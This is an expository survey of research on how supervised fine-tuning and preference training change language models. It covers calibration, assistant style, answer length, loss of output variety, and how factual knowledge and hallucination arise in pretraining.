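### Token probabilities on multiple-choice questions

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, and it is usually cited for the claim that RLHF harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes their calibration worse even when accuracy improves. The Olmo 3 report contains no calibration results, but the versions from each stage are public, so such a test would be easy to run.

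Comparisons between a base model and a finished assistant usually mix the effect of further training with the effect of putting the assistant's questions in a chat template, which marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated these effects by testing six open-weight models in their base version, their post-trained version without the template, and their post-trained version with it. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the answer letter.

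| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained without template | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
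| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

(ECE is in percentage points.)

All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated. On average, post-training raised ECE by 13 points and the template added almost three more, so the chat format explains only a small part of the increase. Developers' post-training recipes differed greatly in how much they worsened calibration. Before the template was added, post-training raised ECE by about two points for Llama 3.1 70B and by more than thirty for Gemma 3 4B. Without the template, the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B was even better calibrated than the Gemma 3 27B base model.

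Some of this damage is easy to undo. A common fix is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With $\tau = 2$, a 90/10 split between two options becomes 75/25. The same $\tau$ is applied to all of a model's probabilities, and choosing it normally requires a set of questions with known answers.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, calibrated the post-trained model against its base model instead of known answers. They chose the temperature $\tau$ that brought the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This reduced Gemma 3 12B's average expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU from 23.7 to 8.6 points, compared with 9.8 for temperature scaling with known answers. They also used Gemma's base model to adjust GPT-4o, whose own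 base model is not public, and reduced its ECE on medical questions from 21.2 to 7.0 points.

The method works only if it leaves out questions on which the two models disagree. Suppose they disagree on a fifth of the questions, where the base model is right 30% of the time and the assistant 50%. The base model's confidence applies to its own answers, not the assistant's. If the assistant copied that confidence exactly, it would be underconfident by 20 points on those questions, or four points overall. Luo and colleagues found that including such questions pushed $\tau$ far too high.

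The success of such a simple repair suggests that much of the miscalibration after post-training comes from probabilities that are too extreme but still carry information about which answers are right. However, the remaining error of seven to nine points is not negligible.

### Sampled confidence in free answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds when models write their own answers instead of choosing a letter on a multiple-choice test. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families.

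The researchers used four sets of questions. TriviaQA contains trivia, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mostly of competition-level ones. Every prompt, for both base models and assistants, began with five worked examples that led the model to reply in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The researchers calculated sampled confidence from 50 replies to each question. They measured calibration error with a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidence levels instead of sorting answers into separate groups.

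Almost all base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated on all four question sets when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration did not visibly depend on accuracy, because weaker base models were right less often than strong ones but were also correspondingly less confident. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the advantage of size may be specific to that format.

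Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Among the overconfident models, too, higher accuracy went with lower calibration error only as much as arithmetic requires. A model that answered each question 50 times and always gave the same answer would have 100% confidence, so its error would be 40 points if it were right 60% of the time, but at most 10 points if it were right 90% of the time. A strong assistant may therefore appear better calibrated than a weak one simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

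These comparisons treat post-training as a single step. To separate its stages, Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a version of it after SFT, and that SFT version after DPO. The base model and the SFT version were both fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was much worse. This agrees with the theory, which predicts calibration after training on next-token loss but does not predict it after DPO. It is also the clearest evidence from this design that preference training, not SFT, harms calibration. But the test covered only one model family, one size and one DPO run, and a model trained using RLHF with a separate reward model might have behaved differently.

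Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems. Suppose that 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach 20 different wrong ones. The right answer is by far the most common, but its share of the attempts, which serves as the model's confidence, is only 60%. If this happens consistently, the model's most common answer is right nearly 100% of the time at 60% confidence. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on the harder ones. Post-training therefore does not always produce overconfidence. Nor is mathematics itself the cause of the miscalibration, because the same base models were well calibrated on the same problems when they answered without reasoning first.

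Nakkiran and colleagues then tested their explanation that a model is calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it begins to write. They added a small trainable component to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to produce, without any reasoning, the answers that the full model would eventually give to the GSM8K problems, whether or not those answers were correct. The original model tended to be better calibrated where this was easier to learn. This is a correlation within one model family on one question set, but a different result would have counted against the explanation.

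### How stable is confidence through SFT?

The Mistral comparison suggests that SFT largely preserves calibration. Other studies have more mixed results, partly because they measure different things under the name "calibration".

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models of 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then gave all of them the same SFT. For each of 20 benchmarks, they asked whether the mixtures that led to high average confidence before SFT also did so afterwards. The correlation averaged 0.66 for the smaller models and 0.41 for the larger ones. The corresponding correlation for accuracy was lower for the smaller models (0.49) than for the larger ones (0.59).

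The persistence depended on the subject. Among the smaller models, the correlation for confidence was 0.87 on commonsense questions and 0.82 on science, but only 0.21 on tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. The choice of pretraining data can therefore still affect confidence after SFT, although the effect was weaker in the larger models. Even the larger models are tiny by current standards, and each correlation rests on only nine models.

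Calibration can change a lot even when the correlation is high. If three models had average confidences of 40%, 50% and 60% before SFT and 70%, 80% and 90% after it, the correlation would be 1. Unless accuracy also rose by at least 30 points, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have changed, and any model that was not underconfident before SFT would have become less well calibrated.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) appears to contradict this stability. It tests 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics) and twelve measures of confidence. After SFT, calibration was worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 of them significant). The paper concludes that the direction of change cannot be predicted from the model before SFT.

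"Calibration" here means something close to what AUROC measures. The score shows how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering, 0 a random one, and a negative score one that is worse than random. Fan and colleagues' result and this one can both be true, because a model's average confidence is separate from how its confidence ranks individual answers.

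The count of 112 against 104 is weaker evidence than it looks. Before SFT, as the paper acknowledges, some of the models continued the text instead of attempting the task, so their confidence had little to do with the quality of a translation or solution. Between the first and last passes of SFT, 110 configurations got worse, but only two of those changes were statistically significant. Some of the models had also already been through instruction training, so the study does not isolate the first step from base model to assistant.

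The even split may be partly an artefact. Two of the twelve measures are average token probability and average token entropy. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, so high entropy means low confidence, and the two measures contain much the same information in opposite directions. In all eighteen combinations of model and task, the paper's figures for the two are nearly equal with opposite signs, such as 0.626 and −0.638 for the model BART on reading comprehension. If the count treated high entropy as high confidence, the same change would appear once as an improvement and once as a deterioration.

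The effect of training length is easier to interpret. The score could fall by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the SFT data to the next. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of why base models are so consistently calibrated, which is that developers watch the loss on held-out text during pretraining and stop before it rises. In SFT, developers often keep training after it rises, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The argument that next-token loss favours calibration doesn't apply to a model trained past that point, so two SFT runs with the same loss function can have different effects.

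Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL models, which read both images and text, before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose. Calibration got worse on some datasets but improved on more of them. The improvement could have occurred because the models started out underconfident or because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

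### Stated confidence

If post-training distorts a model's token probabilities, asking the model how sure it is might work better. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say more cautiously that this is "sometimes" so. Xiong and colleagues, whose 2024 work Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also discuss, found that stated confidence tends to be too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty.

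Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated their before-and-after comparison with three ways of measuring a model's confidence. They showed each model an MMLU question with each of the four options in turn as the answer. They then measured the probability it gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, asked it to give its confidence as a percentage, or asked it to choose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows average ECE for the six models, in percentage points.

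| Way of asking | Base | Post-trained, with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 10 | 29 |
| Percentage | 39 | 61 |
| Phrase | 34 | 50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher after post-training for every model and every way of asking. But base models also did badly when they had to state their confidence in numbers or words. A base model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still write a percentage that bears little relation to them, because it predicts the percentage as it would any other text. Good calibration before post-training is therefore limited to token probabilities and sampled answers.

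The same post-trained models had an average ECE of 61 points for percentages and 22 points when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter. This gap does not refute Tian and colleagues, because the two figures are not comparable. Only one option in four is right, so a model that replied "90%" to every option would have an ECE of 65 points. The probabilities of the four letters must add up to 100%, which rules out this kind of error. A fairer comparison would ask the model only about the answer it had chosen. The experiment does show that the models readily expressed high confidence in wrong answers supplied by someone else.

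A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In a further experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation and changed nothing else. When the answer appeared as the assistant's own, average confidence was 16 points higher measured by the probability of "true", 18 points higher in percentages, and 27 points higher in phrases. The effect varied widely between models, with percentages rising by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by less than two for Llama 3.1 70B.

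Since the answer was identical in both cases, greater knowledge of the subject cannot explain the difference. Calibration was also worse when the answer was presented as the model's own, by 10 to 26 points of ECE on average, depending on how the model was asked for its confidence. As an easy remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend copying the model's answer into a user message and asking for its confidence there. The experiment compares two prompts for the same finished model, not two stages of training, so it can't show whether SFT or preference training introduced the bias. It does show that a model's measured confidence depends on how the tester arranges the conversation.

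### What a before-and-after comparison cannot separate

Stages differ in their data as well as their objective. For InstructGPT, SFT used answers written by people. The reward model was trained on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, more than twice as many as in SFT, and reinforcement learning used the model's own answers to 31,000 prompts. A difference between the SFT and RLHF models could come from the reward, the additional prompts, or the switch from human-written to model-generated text. The Mistral comparison has the same weakness, because the DPO version was trained with a new loss function, on new data and for longer.

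The effect of a later stage also depends on the earlier ones, so the contributions of the stages don't simply add up. RLHF raises or lowers the probabilities of answers that the SFT model already gives, so the same reward can affect different starting models differently. InstructGPT hallucinated more often than the SFT model but far less often than GPT-3, and these rates don't show what RLHF would have done to GPT-3 without SFT. OpenAI described the whole procedure as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since post-training took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. On that view, some of the improvement seen after post-training comes from pretraining.

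The apparent effect of a training stage can depend on the prompt. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, the largest GPT-3 model scored 27.5 out of 100 without examples in the prompt, and the SFT model scored 15.8. With a few worked examples, the scores were 35.3 and 35.9, so fine-tuning no longer appeared to do any damage. Base models usually need examples and assistants usually do not, so no single way of prompting is neutral for both.

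For most public models, the comparison is even coarser because developers release only a base version and a final assistant. The differences between them may come from SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning with checked answers, and the base version may already have trained on instructions during midtraining. To attribute an effect to one cause, researchers have to start several training runs from the same model and vary only the objective or only the data.

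## Experiments on where the assistant's style comes from

Several groups have run experiments of this kind on style. Others have tried to get a base model to write like an assistant through prompting alone, which shows how much of the assistant's style comes from pretraining.

### What a base model can already write

A base model takes its register from the text it continues. In the University of New Mexico guide's example, the model continues a textbook chapter in the style of a textbook. A bare question gives little sign of what kind of document it belongs to. So besides inventing further questions, the model may repeat the one it received, add background or answer unhelpfully, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues observe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023).

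"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared a base model with Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF. At every position in 1,000 of the chat model's answers, the study gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token came first in 77.7% of positions and among the top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly openings, connectives and caveats, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model would also have chosen the breed's name and weight. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had SFT but no RLHF, differed from their base models in similar places, so RLHF is not needed to produce this pattern.

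These percentages understate what training changed. The base model always continued from text the assistant had written, and the two models disagreed most in the first few tokens. After "Thank you for asking! The", a base model can continue in the same style, but it would seldom have started that way. Rankings also miss changes in probability. If training moves the split between two tokens from 60/40 to 92/8, the same token still ranks first and the position counts as unchanged, although the model has become much more confident.

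If the opening matters so much, a prompt might be enough. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens. It describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three example exchanges, with answers in ChatGPT's manner: a friendly opening, a list where one is useful, and a short summary. GPT-4 then scored answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including these two:

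| Model | Version | Engaging | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base, question only | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| | Base, plain examples | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| | Base, URIAL | 4.65 | 4.16 |
| | After SFT and RLHF | 4.70 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | Base, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| | After SFT | 4.47 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base, URIAL | 4.85 | 4.65 |
| | After SFT and RLHF | 4.75 | 4.54 |

A base model can therefore adopt the polite, organised manner without any change to its parameters. The factual scores are harder to interpret. Llama 2 7B gained 0.6 points for accuracy when URIAL replaced the plain examples, but three stock examples can't have supplied the facts for 800 varied instructions. The fuller answers may have included more of what the model had learned, or GPT-4 may have rated better-looking answers as more accurate. Scores from a language model can't show which explanation is right. Even with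 URIAL, the open models remained weak at coding and mathematics.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to its assistant persona. The researchers extracted this direction from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then shifted the base versions' activity along it while they completed sentences about their own purpose and traits. The completions described helpful human characters more often and mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose less often. This suggests that the assistant persona builds mainly on kinds of people the base model could already portray, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. The experiment covers two models and measures how they describe themselves, not whether their answers are right.

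### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Newer base models may also have learned the manner from other assistants. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) were able to assemble a large training set from ChatGPT answers that people had already posted online, without using OpenAI's service. The website ShareGPT alone supplied about 90,000 conversations before filtering. Developers who have collected web text since then have probably collected some of this material too, unless they filtered it out. Olmo 3's exposure to assistant-style text is known, because its developers deliberately put instruction data into midtraining.

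This shows that chatbot transcripts are available, but not how much of a new model's style they explain. The Llama 2 base model wrote much like an assistant without them when given three examples to follow. According to Meta, its pretraining data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. If a base model from 2026 answers politely without any examples, it may be drawing on old forum posts or on transcripts of other chatbots. To find out which, a developer would have to pretrain the same model with and without the transcripts.

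### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how little SFT is needed to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users, out of the many it already knows. If so, a small set of SFT examples should be enough.

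"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from websites, chiefly Stack Exchange and wikiHow, whose answers already resembled a helpful assistant's. The researchers removed Stack Exchange answers that were short or written in the first person. They also wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

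Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These assistants had different base models, so the results can't isolate the effect of post-training. Alpaca 65B is better for this purpose because it had the same base model as LIMA. Raters tended to prefer LIMA even though Alpaca 65B was trained on 52,000 SFT examples.

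The researchers also fine-tuned a 7B model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, selected with or without their filters. ChatGPT rated the model trained on filtered answers half a point higher for helpfulness on a six-point scale. But the filters selected for both well-regarded answers and an assistant-like manner, so either could explain the gain.

All these comparisons measured how good an answer seemed to a judge. They support the claim that a thousand examples can establish a style, but they are much weaker evidence that SFT leaves factual knowledge untouched, since an error would affect the result only if a judge noticed it.

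### Copying ChatGPT's answers

Gudibande and colleagues measured style and accuracy separately. They fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. Their similarity is roughly the best an imitator could achieve.

| | LLaMA before SFT | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
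|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The tone developed fastest, reaching 99% after only 20 million tokens. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

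Accuracy, however, fell. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 7B model's score dropped from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

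The scores may have fallen because of the form of the models' answers, not because the models had forgotten facts. The test accepts only an exact match with a short reference answer, and the models had learned to write conversational paragraphs. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, the scores rose to 22 and 27, and format may explain part of that rise too. The main finding still holds, because the imitation models wrote like ChatGPT and won over raters without becoming more accurate on any benchmark the researchers tried.

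The experiment also makes it harder to tell which stage supplies the style. The imitation models had SFT but no RLHF, yet they picked up a style that OpenAI had produced with both. Human preferences can therefore shape an assistant that has had no preference training, if its SFT examples come from one that has. Chatbot text in pretraining data can have the same effect.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

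*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis by giving base models only the shallow part of what an aligned model had learned, the changes that restyle its token choices. This was enough to make the outputs safe and non-toxic. But the base models still did worse than the fully aligned ones on school mathematics and TruthfulQA, which suggests post-training had changed more than style.

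Other critics, including Lambert, object that performance on many tasks goes on improving through a great deal of post-training, which seems odd if the ability was there from the start. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the hypothesis had never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They replace these terms with a measure of how much information someone must add to a model to make it perform a task well:

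$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P$ is a computer program that can use the model's parameters $\theta$, and $C$ is the length of the shortest such program that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$. The length includes any prompt, fine-tuning examples or small set of extra parameters that the program contains. No one can compute $C$ exactly, but the length of any program that reaches this score is an upper limit on it.

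The researchers tested this on mathematics, translation and instruction following with SmolLM3 3B and two Olmo 3 models. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Base models could match the scores of post-trained ones, but often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best. Post-training shortened these programs by several orders of magnitude.

This supports the view that most of the ability comes from pretraining, but the new version of the hypothesis is weaker. It allows post-training to make any change that takes little added information, and such a change can affect accuracy as well as tone. The result does not show that post-training affects only style, because mathematics scores measure whether answers are right.

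### Answer length, lists and formatting

RLHF has long tended to make answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of its apparent benefit comes from length alone. Starting from SFT versions of LLaMA 7B, they ran PPO with reward models trained on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and artificial comparisons of chatbot replies (RLCD). They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considered only length:

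$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, where $L$ is between 120 and 250 depending on the dataset. Language models, used in place of human raters, compared the answers with those of the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length after SFT, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
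| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against SFT, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The researchers compared the rewards of SFT and PPO answers of similar length to measure how much of the gain was not due to length. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained. A model trained with a reward that ignored what the answers said also won about as often as one trained with a reward based on preferences.

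Length alone doesn't explain those wins. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Training on the length-only reward produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model discourages padding and repetition, so the model has to lengthen its answers with more description. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

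They traced most of the bias to the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.72. Balancing the preference data by length removed this correlation, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The original reward model had apparently learned little from these data except that people tended to choose longer answers.

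The experiment measured the preferences of simulated raters, not accuracy, and those raters may themselves have favoured long answers. Preference training can lengthen or shorten replies, depending on the comparisons used. Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, was trained on preference data chosen to favour short replies.

The evidence on lists and other formatting is weaker. Lin and colleagues presume that ChatGPT uses so many lists because its reward model learned from raters who liked them. The University of New Mexico guide gives a similar explanation for the headings and bold type in Ministral's replies, but also attributes them to the SFT examples. Neither source tested its explanation. The imitation experiment shows that SFT alone can teach a model when to use a list, so frequent lists alone don't show that an assistant was trained with RLHF.

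### Loss of variety

An assistant also tends to give similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B that summarised Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much these varied in wording, meaning and logical content (measured by counting contradictions). RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning but not in logical content. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, which suggests a house style. GPT-4 still preferred the RLHF summaries.

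When the researchers used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, the summaries of different posts were no less varied in wording or meaning. The reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety under RLHF, so the reinforcement learning also mattered. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the SFT model should have preserved variety, but it reduced it further. In a separate test on instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

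Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters' taste for familiar text is partly responsible. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers to a prompt had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. The researchers model this taste as an addition to the reward:

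$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the answer's actual merit, $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the base model gives it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for familiar text. If several answers are equally good, the exact solution of the RLHF objective raises their old probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales them. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 6, and a 60/40 split becomes 92/8. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A small liking for the familiar can therefore make an assistant give nearly the same joke every time, even if raters see nothing wrong with the others. (Their possible dislike of hedging is a separate matter.)

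Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also reduce variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tülu 3 70B, whose developers released a version from each training stage, on a scale from 0 to 100%. It fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so SFT caused most of the loss. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also finds that the two stages affect variety differently, depending on whether one measures token probabilities or whole outputs.

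In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the comparison using 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B and 15 tasks. The table shows the percentage of the base model's variety in meaning that remained after each stage.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
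| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost their variety at different points. Think's SFT data came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from more sources, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. This is plausible but not certain, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, not the base model. The RL-Zero result is clearer evidence that reinforcement learning need not destroy variety when it starts from the base model and uses no human preferences.

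On a story-writing task, Think's answers were much less varied in meaning than the base model's, although their wording was more varied. A language model acting as judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on this task but won only about half of its comparisons.

Some of the variety lost in post-training consisted of wrong answers. On school mathematics, the base model and its post-trained versions all solved 94–97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but the success rate of a single attempt rose from 56% for the base model to 93% for Think. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on short programming tasks and 83% on instructions about format, so on the format instructions the models had mostly stopped giving acceptable alternatives. Sampled confidence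 rises whether the lost answers were wrong or acceptable, because repeated answers agree more often.

Prompting can restore some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. It raised variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and with it Tülu 3 after DPO recovered about two thirds of its base model's variety. The stated probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with just asking for many answers, on questions that have many correct ones. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 87% of the possibilities when it also had to give probabilities and 93% when it did not, while Llama 8B did about equally well with either prompt. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, switching off Think's written reasoning restored almost no variety and made its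 answers less accurate.

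## Experiments on factual knowledge in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A thousand supervised fine-tuning examples are enough to give a base model an assistant's style. A model needs more repetition to learn facts, and it learns most of them in pretraining. If the fine-tuning examples contain facts that the base model lacks, they can make the assistant less reliable on questions it could already answer.

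### How often a fact appears in the corpus

A language model's accuracy on a fact rises with the number of pretraining documents that mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each trivia question, the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They then tested models trained on the same corpora. The largest, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

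In a sample of 300 of these documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents may state the fact only about three times. The singleton-rate bound covers facts that appear once, but BLOOM also missed most facts that appeared several times.

Rare facts might be harder for some reason other than their rarity. To check, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. For the second run, they chose questions ranging from those with few relevant documents to those with many, and deleted all of those documents, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, most of which the first model had also got wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse overall, so the missing documents probably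 caused most of the drop.

Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, the researchers estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on these questions without access to outside sources. The estimate assumed only size would change, but developers have since changed the data and training methods too. Rare facts remain a recognised weakness, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how models still lose or distort them.

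### Facts and hallucinations emerge together

Web text is too messy to show when a model learns a particular fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models on invented biographies. Each biography gave six facts about a person, such as birthplace and employer, and none could be worked out from the others. The tests used wordings that the model had never seen for that person, so memorizing whole sentences did not help.

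The models learned in three phases. They quickly picked up how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their performance then plateaued, and the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the network developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the position where the model predicts the answer. When the researchers supplied these patterns from an already trained model, the plateau disappeared. The models learned facts about individuals only in the third phase.

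Hallucinations began in the same phase. Until then, for a person not in its training data, a model assigned each birthplace a probability based on how common it was, which is the best possible guess without information about that person. Once the model could recall the people in its training data, it also gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in it. It was still less confident about them than about people in the data, so its confidence still helped somewhat in identifying unreliable answers.

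These models had no SFT, no human feedback and no false training data. Their overconfidence seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated. A possible explanation is that the biographies repeatedly described the same people, so treating every name as familiar never increased the training loss. New names appear constantly in web text, so doing the same there would increase the loss. If this conjecture is right, calibration depends on how often the training data include things the model has not seen before.

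### Falsehoods copied from the corpus

Repeating a statement in the training data does not make a model more truthful if the statement is false. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) define an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer that is likely under the model's training distribution. They wrote 817 questions to provoke such answers, on subjects including health, law and superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. A much smaller one gave a true but useless reply about mirrors reflecting light.

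The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. The odd phrasing of the questions did not cause this trend, because larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure. Part of the trend arose because small models gave more answers that were true but uninformative.

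The test was also designed to be hard for GPT-3. Lin and colleagues arrived at 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 model reliably got right. But the same trend appeared in other model families, which were not used to choose the questions.

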